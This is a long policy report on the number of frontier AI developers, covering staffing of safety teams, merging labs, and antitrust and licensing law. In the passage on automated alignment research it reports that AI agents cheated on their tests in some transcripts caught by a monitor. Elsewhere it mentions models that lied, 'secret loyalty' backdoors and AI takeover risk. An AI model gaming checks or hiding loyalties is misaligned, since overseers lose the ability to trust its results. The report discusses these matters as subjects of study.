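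The earlier result can reverse if a team needs a minimum size to be useful. If teams of fewer than 60 achieve nothing, splitting 100 people evenly into two teams wastes all of them. With 20 more researchers, both teams would reach 60 and the even split would again be better, at 0.70 compared with 0.45. The real threshold may be far below 60. Mint reports that a core team of about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's Claude should behave.

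Another reader thought the answer depended on whether safety at a developer was an "O-ring" or a "Swiss-cheese" process. In an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one weak part can ruin everything, so a few good researchers can do little for a company that is careless elsewhere. In a Swiss-cheese process, several imperfect layers of protection cover one another's holes, so even a small team adds something at a careless company.

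Another reason to gather is that one company might become good enough to set an example. One person who replied to Xu had spent tens of hours or more learning about the cultures of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and trying to influence them. They thought Google DeepMind was too large to fix and Anthropic was not yet careful enough, but that Anthropic might become "the one actually good scaling lab". Someone else argued that people overestimated the difference between the companies, because Google DeepMind had thought more about international coordination.

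Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has explained in detail why he chose Anthropic. He wanted to help write the document that describes Claude's character and values, because he thought the work suited his skills and that he could do it better there than elsewhere. He also expected to learn how alignment plans work in practice, and he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about that of some competitors.

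Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too many people who worry about AI risk. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and a single failure there could affect a large part of the field. He sees some benefit in having more colleagues with the same focus, but mostly accepts that his move to Anthropic worsens the concentration. His argument for the move is strongest for a job that exists mainly at one company, and weaker for a researcher whose work would be equally useful at several.

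Carlsmith thinks a frontier company can help the whole industry by developing good ways to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. Anthropic's record is mixed. It committed to outside evaluators before its rivals did, but it dropped its pledge to pause. Wiblin also criticises it for circulating a draft federal bill that would require a judge to approve any government order to stop training and would make the order expire after 45 days. A company with many safety researchers may still not support strong outside controls.

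### Founding another developer

Some people who worried about safety started their own companies instead of joining an existing one. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found Anthropic. Founders can choose a company's leaders and rules from the start, but they also add a competitor to the race.

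Suppose four developers each have a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and safety-minded people start a fifth with a risk of 2 per cent. If the overall risk depends only on which developer wins, and each is equally likely to win, it falls from 10 to 8.4 per cent. The gain disappears if the new competitor makes the other four hurry and raises each one's risk to 12 per cent, or if the founders all came from one developer and their departure raises its risk to 18 per cent.

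If any developer can cause the catastrophe, the newcomer raises the combined risk from 34.4 to 35.7 per cent. But it offsets this increase if its example leads each of the others to reduce its own risk only slightly, from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. The argument over Anthropic therefore depends mainly on how it has changed other companies, which is hard to observe.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world. He accepts that it makes the race worse, speeds up AI development and adds to the risky use of AI, but he expects the good it can do as a leading company to outweigh this. He feels worse about today's industry without Anthropic in it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Critics of the company reply that its founders had already sped up the field at OpenAI by building much larger language models, which drew in other companies.

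Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened if Anthropic had not been founded. Its founding added little to the race if a less careful company would soon have taken its place, but much more if its founders could have slowed OpenAI by staying or if nobody else would have competed so strongly.

A safety-minded developer could also leave the race later. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out, even if no other developer does, and turn to advocacy or published alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. A reader of his essay asked whether investors would replace Amodei. By the reader's understanding, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors could not dismiss him on their own, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change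 the trust first.

### When AI systems do the research

The effect of team size changes if AI systems can do much of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up the development of new models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a partial answer that August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

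The study covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes using it to train a small model on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent used the scores to try again. Another AI system checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

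The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the proposals covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

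Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Excluding the chips used for training, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher costs for eight hours. Anthropic released the software so that other developers could use it. A developer with few alignment researchers could therefore do some of this work cheaply, which weakens the case for sending people there to fix well-understood failures.

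There is still a case for sending people who can judge difficult research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise. Even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, their results may contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a developer could wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. The August study avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that already had tests. Even so, agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 research transcripts that an AI monitor examined. At two hours per transcript, a person would need about 20 months of full-time work to check them all.

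Computing power would also become a tighter limit. Agents need chips to run and to train the models they study, and researchers cannot take chips with them when they change employers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, much faster than a company can train experienced researchers. If one developer has a million chips and another has 100,000, persuading the first to give safety one more percentage point of its chips would add 10,000, a tenth of the second's total. A few people with influence over how a large developer uses its chips might achieve more than a big team at a smaller company. This favours having safety staff at every developer with a lot of compute, especially where managers would otherwise use little of it for safety.

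Some experiments also require access to a model before its release. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours finding ways to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Researchers elsewhere could not have run this test because they did not have the early model. To use the method on its own unreleased models, each developer would need in-house safety staff or outside researchers with access to those models.

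## The case for and against fewer projects

If the leading developers merged, safety researchers would no longer have to choose between them. Nobody has merged frontier AI projects on that scale, so whether a merger would make AI safer overall is a matter of judgement. No published survey seems to have asked experts how many projects would be best. The closest is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which reports how far 51 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society agreed with 50 statements about what the laboratories should do.

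Most of the debate has taken place in a few essays and the replies to them. The most detailed essay is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They ask what would happen if all Western projects merged, or all but the leading one closed, leaving one project to train the base models. "Western" here mostly means American, because they expect no plausible developers outside the United States and China.

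### Racing at home and with China

A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat. Davidson and Hadshar think this would reduce racing less than it seems to, because teams inside the project might still compete and because regulation could slow down several projects as well as one. Rivals can also push one another to be safer by looking for faults in each other's systems, publishing safety research to appear responsible, and trying to win customers who can recognise a safer product.

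One reader replied that AI companies had shown no such race to the top over the previous year. The reader later pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers had used them anyway. A co-author, apparently Davidson, agreed but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. Anthropic's mixed record in 2026 gives some support to both sides.

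Combining American projects could either calm or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might speed up American research and lengthen the American lead, which would reduce the pressure to hurry and leave time for a pause later. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, however long its lead. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the race would probably intensify.

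Another reader thought China's incentive to steal a model should depend on what the model can do, not on how many projects there are. Davidson and Hadshar answered that a government's decision to pool everything would convince China that AGI mattered above all else and that the United States meant to dominate. This seems likely if the government presents the project as a race against China. Still, China may be unable to respond in kind. Davidson and Hadshar concede that they could be wrong if China lacks computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there.

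In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how decisive a lead would be. They describe several independent catastrophic risks, some of which could arise long after the first AGI and would remain even if that AGI were aligned. If they are right, building AGI first would not guarantee victory, and beating China would be a weaker reason to merge developers. Merging American developers would also not directly affect other countries' projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares development by several competing powers to Russian roulette, in which the least cautious power may determine the outcome.

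### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without doing the research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably more help from the government. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more people could leak the secrets. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that one project would probably be more secure, but thought the important question was whether several could be secure enough. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects well enough to resist most state hackers.

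A merged project could also be a bigger target. If the government merged three laboratories of 100 employees each and expanded the staff to 1,000, spies would have more than three times as many people to approach. China might also start its most serious attacks earlier, before the project's defences were ready, although the models it stole then would be weaker.

Davidson and Hadshar think merging projects is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has more resources and a stronger motive. The security argument for merging is therefore strongest if the government cannot or will not protect several companies.

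### Whether one project would be slower

One reader thought the essay had missed the most important point, that centralisation would greatly slow progress. The reader's example was nuclear fusion, where many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one type of reactor, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, so the concentration of funding may have resulted from the difficulty of fusion. One reader also argued that the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison, because there was almost no Western work on an atomic bomb to merge, so the project clearly sped things up.

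A merged AI project could also be faster. It could combine the companies' chips, charge monopoly prices, and pay researchers less because they would have fewer other employers.

Slower progress would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledged that they had treated a slowdown mainly as a threat to the American lead, but they did not want bureaucracy that slowed everything down and made the project less competent. A pause at a dangerous point would be more useful than a general delay, which could also hold up safety work.

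### Power in one place

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. With several projects, each has competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, such as building a "secret loyalty" into its AI so that its advice subtly favours a few people. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker ones, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

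The government could require a single project to sell access to its models and forbid it from lobbying politicians. But the project would sell access only because a policy required it, and the people in charge could change that policy, whereas companies with competitors have to sell their products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan that seemed robust enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control, but the project would still have to follow them once it became powerful.

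Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks private companies are the greater danger. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, and that no country controls its military power by letting many companies have their own nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against leaving companies unsupervised, but a government can supervise several companies without merging them.

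One reader thought Davidson and Hadshar's case depended on a low estimate of the risk of AI takeover, because it matters less which people hold power if AI systems take control. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, but replied that merging projects might not be safer even if the risk were higher, since it could intensify the race with China.

They think the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also think that how well a government designs either arrangement matters much more than the choice between them.

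### The case for merging

Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily into a government-backed project, perhaps as a joint venture with defence contracts like Boeing's. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks this project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, whereas competing laboratories would need everyone's agreement to slow down, and some would be willing to neglect safety.

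In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the leading American company was 2.3 months ahead of the next American company and 6.6 months ahead of the best Chinese one. These figures suggest that merging all the American developers would have almost tripled the lead over the nearest competitor, even if the merged project was no faster. The extra time would help only if China had not stolen the model and the project's leaders chose to use that time.

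A merged project could also stop with a single decision. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which alignment tests give ambiguous results just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the latest model, and someone must decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks regulation would be too slow for this and wants a single chain of command. He is not confident that a government project would decide well, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar added that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people have to be convinced, though a government that closely oversaw several companies might be able to halt them all.

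Finally, merging would pool staff and chips. In the earlier example of 100 safety researchers, merging two equal teams would raise the chance of success from 0.63 to 0.86, and nobody would have to guess which developer would matter. These benefits assume that the merged project keeps all the researchers and listens to them. One reader of the Forethought essay feared that an American project launched soon would have a leader who did not care about the dangers.

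Some people outside national security circles also favour government control. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. According to SoylentNews, Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current trajectory.

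Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The closest equivalent so far is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Formal models only partly support Aschenbrenner's plan. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation or a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments.

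### The case for several

People who prefer several projects doubt that anyone can choose the best organisation in advance. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar listed some of the thousands of small decisions that affect a project's speed, such as whom to promote and how to debug a training run. They thought a poorly run organisation with ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the better-run ones pull ahead. Competition mostly rewards speed, though, and rewards care only if customers, staff or regulators punish careless companies.

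Several projects can also try different approaches to alignment. But each new project adds a risk of building a misaligned system, as in the urn argument. Hadshar replied that it was not obvious that going from one project to two or three would do harm overall. Having several projects helps less if they all use the same methods, as Dung and Mai's comparison suggests they largely do. A merged project could support rival teams, but the same managers would decide which ones kept their chips.

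Davidson thought that closing all but one of the five leading laboratories, chosen at random, would make it meaningfully less likely that anyone would produce strong evidence of AI systems scheming against their developers. Outsiders can also compare developers when there are several. If two find signs of deception in a new kind of model and a third reports none, a regulator has a reason to check the third one's tests that it would not have if the third were the only project. A merged project might also publish less, since racing between countries tends to encourage secrecy.

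### Arrangements in between

A few companies could continue under common rules. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, for example, that a central body could approve each attempt to train a much more capable model. In Gan's model, a strict common rule for three companies reduces risk far more than cutting their number to two.

Davidson and Hadshar also suggest limiting how far one company can get ahead, perhaps by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would reduce the concentration of power, but it would also shorten the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues instead favor extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risk, while avoiding regulation that could concentrate power in a few companies.

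Another proposal, made in the replies to Davidson and Hadshar, is a shared project that would train base models, test them for catastrophic dangers and build AI agents for its own research. More than five companies would then adapt the models, sell them and test them for particular uses. The shared project could not sell products or lobby, so it would have less power than an ordinary monopoly. No Western rival would race it to train bigger base models.

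The shared project would still have the strongest systems before anyone else, and someone would have to enforce the limits on it. The companies might also race in the later stages of training. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after base training, so the rules would have to limit that too.

An international project would divide power among countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. It could slow down for a few months at a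 time because it would have a monopoly.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block these decisions but not make them alone. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights and could switch off the data centres, though according to the proposal the United States might not accept this.

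The United States might join to share costs and secure its supply of chips, which depends on other members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a temporary arrangement, and the draft treaty would require a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The proposal's author considers such a project desirable but has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

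China could join later as an ordinary member. In their replies, Davidson and Hadshar said the case for merging American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, because the US government can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. They thought such an agreement was very unlikely. Readers also expected spies to pass the shared project's findings to secret national projects.

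### Facts and values

Most of these disagreements are about facts that nobody yet knows, such as how China would respond and whether a merged project would be faster. Others are about values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging would lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 8 per cent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 5 per cent. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be half as bad as a takeover should favour merging, while someone who thinks they would be equally bad should oppose it. If merging instead lowered the chance of a takeover from 30 to 24 per cent, with the same increase in the chance of a dictatorship, both should favour it.

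People disagree about whether losing control to AI would be worse than a human dictatorship. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar would rather have almost any human group in control than lose control to AI. Davidson and Hadshar replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. They also put more weight than some of their readers on everyone having access to advanced AI. One reader thought people could wait a few more years for its benefits, but Davidson and Hadshar feared that even a short period of very unequal access could shift power permanently.

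Governments could answer some of the open questions without merging any projects. They could try to protect several laboratories from theft and have friendly hackers test the defences. China's response to a single American project is harder to predict, and a merger would be difficult to reverse because the merged project would have an interest in keeping its power. This favours trying common rules and better security first. However, if Aschenbrenner is right that spies will steal superintelligence from private companies, the United States could lose the lead that a merged project was supposed to use for safety work while it waits.

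## Laws and policies that change the number of developers

Governments already affect how many frontier developers there are, mostly through laws they wrote for other reasons. Merger control, for example, keeps rivals separate to protect customers, regardless of the effect on safety. The table lists the main policies.

| Policy | Effect on the number of developers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
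| Merger control | Keeps strong rivals from combining | In force |
| Licence to train above a compute threshold | Keeps out developers that cannot get one | Proposed, but no US law requires one |
| Export controls on chips | Slow Chinese developers | In force |
| Public computing power and data | Help universities and small firms | Small programmes |
| Limits on open-weight release | Would weaken followers that publish their models | No general US ban |
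| Duties to plan and report | Add fixed costs for large developers | In force in California, due in New York in January 2027 |

### Mergers, takeovers and hiring deals

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the three main things US antitrust law prohibits: anticompetitive agreements, improper ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, and mergers that harm competition.

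The 2023 US merger guidelines measure market concentration by the sum of squared market shares, the same index used in the study of English hospitals. US agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises this index by more than 0.01 to a level above 0.18. A merger between two of five equal developers would raise the index from 0.2 to 0.28. A merger between two developers with 5 per cent of the market each would add only 0.005. Merger control is therefore more likely to let weak developers combine than strong ones.

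A merger of leading developers would need to satisfy several authorities. State attorneys general can sue to block a merger on their own, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*. Twelve states did so in July 2026, after the Department of Justice declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the states settled in September in return for promises that included releasing 30 films a year in cinemas. Enforcers increasingly favour such settlements, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). AI developers might likewise win approval by promising to keep selling access to their models. The authorities would probably give less weight to a claim that the merged company would be more careful, because they assess competition.

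A takeover by a company from another industry does not change the number of developers. In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, which now competes as SpaceXAI and has a richer parent.

Hiring deals can remove a competitor without a conventional merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including its chief executive, and paid to license its models. Inflection then stopped trying to build the most capable systems. Britain's competition authority decided it could review the deal as a merger, but allowed it. Such deals can remove a possible frontier developer before it has enough customers to affect the concentration index.

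### Agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn an agreement to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without examining its effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If rival developers agree to delay their models, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output.

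Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

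Felstead assesses the four ways of pausing that Alaga and Schuett described in *Coordinated pausing*.

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause when a model fails a test | Considerable |
| Each makes its own contract with a shared auditor, and all pause when one fails | Uncertain, but an independent auditor with objective tests would help |
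| A law requires them to pause | None |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, testing and exchange of technical information. Partners that notify the government also owe only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose an antitrust lawsuit. Felstead thinks developers could probably design safety tests together under this act. But it excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of a partner's products, so it may not protect an agreement to pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also concludes that the act gives only partial protection.

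Uncertainty about antitrust law may have limited even modest cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would bring more antitrust scrutiny.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the call, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If their argument succeeds, developers may hesitate even to say publicly that they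 would slow down if their rivals did.

### Proposed changes to antitrust law

Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. This kind of exemption would cover warnings and technical help more clearly than it would cover a joint slowdown.

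The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance on collaboration between competitors without waiting for Congress. They withdrew their previous guidelines in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines offered a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. In an industry of five developers, at most two could have worked together within the safety zone. It would not have covered an agreement among all five, although an agreement on safety works best when every developer joins.

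Developers can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would sue over a particular plan. Its answer describes only its present intentions and does not stop customers from suing.

Developers disagree about whether they need a waiver for safety conversations. Amodei asked for a narrow one, while Altman said that OpenAI does not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

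Officials have been sceptical that developers need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former enforcers who think existing law already allows genuine safety work. The Department of Justice is reportedly considering guidance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The most common view among the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts was also that developers need guidance but not an exemption. Guidance would probably settle whether developers may share warnings about dangerous behaviour, but an agreement to limit the speed of development would remain legally risky unless a law required it.

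### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer can also leave the race voluntarily. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would reduce the number of developers by one and strengthen the leader.

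The promise was still in the charter when Felstead wrote about it in March 2026, but OpenAI has apparently never invoked it. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define what counts as a safety-conscious project or as close to AGI. OpenAI could therefore decline to help almost any rival without clearly breaking the promise.

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. This promise suits a race with one clear leader better than a close one. Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest models eight days apart in November 2026. If both had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could still expect to finish first and keep competing.

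Antitrust law is another problem for OpenAI's promise. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it needs the rival's consent to help, and Felstead thinks a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to take a competitor's product off the market. Helping is the most useful part of the promise because it would give the more careful project access to OpenAI's staff and chips, but it is also the part most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

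### Licences above a compute threshold

A licensing law would require developers to get permission before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. California's act uses such a threshold only to decide which developers must follow its rules. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model's training or release.

The training-compute threshold largely determines how many developers need a licence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. By Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold covers xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. California's threshold of 10^26 covers only Grok 4 of these three, and a threshold of 10^27 would cover none.

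Developers can also stay under a fixed threshold more easily as training methods improve. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training every eight months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls at that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. Followers could then match today's leaders without a licence. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, they would cover more developers far from the frontier.

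A licensing requirement that delays only the leading developers shortens their lead, so a policy meant to limit the number of developers could bring more of them close to the frontier.

### Chips, public computers and open models

The United States requires companies to get permission before they sell its most advanced chips to China. These controls slow Chinese developers but do not remove them, and four were within a year of the best score in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. The government can relax the controls quickly, as President Trump did in December 2025 when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The controls encourage smuggling and more efficient training, and they may make the rivalry more hostile. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater hostility between teams makes them less careful.

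Public funding can bring in new developers. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) recommends opening government datasets, funding shared research on problems such as alignment, and building public computing clusters like California's CalCompute and New York's Empire AI. Empire AI started with about $400 million, whereas a leading company's data centre will soon cost tens of billions. Public clusters of Empire AI's size are more likely to support university safety research than to create another frontier developer.

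Some legal scholars want governments to finance competitors because they expect AI to become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib reply that later firms can enter the market cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek spent just over $5 million on the final training of its better V3 model, released in late 2024. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, but other firms can now use its method. Goldstein and Salib would have governments do nothing about market power for now, partly because some of it rewards innovation.

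Cheap followers also push down profits, which could leave developers with less money for safety.

Many low-cost followers publish their models' weights. A ban on releasing weights above some level of capability would not stop them from training, but it would make it harder for them to win customers who want to run models on their own computers. It would also keep attackers from downloading new models above that level and removing their safeguards. However, outside researchers would lose strong models to study, and leading companies would face less pressure to lower prices. An American ban could stop American firms from publishing weights, but not Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models.

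### What compliance costs

California's act requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California and Illinois.

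Suppose complying with all three laws costs $5 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but less than 0.01 per cent for Anthropic at its August 2026 revenue rate. Relative to revenue, the smaller company's burden would be about 130 times as heavy, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of the chips needed to reach the frontier, so these laws are unlikely to determine who can compete.

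The delay caused by a licensing requirement would matter more than the paperwork. A start-up with enough money for one year would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait for a licence, while an established developer could keep selling its existing models.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of regulation say large AI companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the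 AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Frazier explains how approval rules like those for drugs could make AI less safe. Long trials and reviews keep small drug companies out, so established ones can keep relying on sales of their old medicines. Regulators also tend to worry more about a new product's risks than about the harm existing products do. AI developers under similar rules might stick to approved training methods even when an untried one would be safer.

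Frazier's other example is Western Union's dominance of the American telegraph. In the 1880s a ten-word message cost 38 cents in the United States, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England.

The objection is much weaker against California's act than against a licence or an exemption, because the act exempts smaller companies from its main duties and requires nobody to wait for approval. A company can also gain from a rule that the public needs. Whether a rule is good depends on its effects, but its supporters' motives are a reason to check who wrote the details.

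Frazier concedes that having many frontier laboratories may make loss of control or theft of model weights more likely, but he accepts this because he thinks concentration is certain to cause stagnation. Harms from stagnation such as high prices are much smaller than a catastrophe, so his conclusion depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 per cent might accept a lot of stagnation to reduce it.

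Governments can also write safety rules that give incumbents less of an advantage. They can set standards themselves after hearing from small firms, give any exemption an end date, and base duties on what a model can do instead of who made it. A capability test would cover a small company with a dangerous model, which a revenue threshold would miss. The company would then have to pay for safeguards, so covering every dangerous model conflicts somewhat with keeping entry easy.

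### Rules that leave the number alone

Other policies try to make each developer more careful without setting the number of developers. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million, or 2 per cent of that. A smaller developer would expect to pay even less, so liability alone may favour thinly funded newcomers. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but a newcomer that could not find an insurer would have to stay out of the market.

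Mandatory audits let regulators and customers see when a developer is careless, but each developer has to pay for its own audits, which is harder for a small company. The White House Accord relies on audits and does not limit the speed of development.

A common rule on pace directly reduces the reward for hurrying, as in Gan's model. A law can impose such a rule without exposing developers to antitrust lawsuits, but a private agreement cannot. If the rule applies only above some level of capability, developers below that level can catch up while the leaders wait. The frontier could then become more crowded but with less racing, because no developer could gain a lead by taking less care than the rule required.
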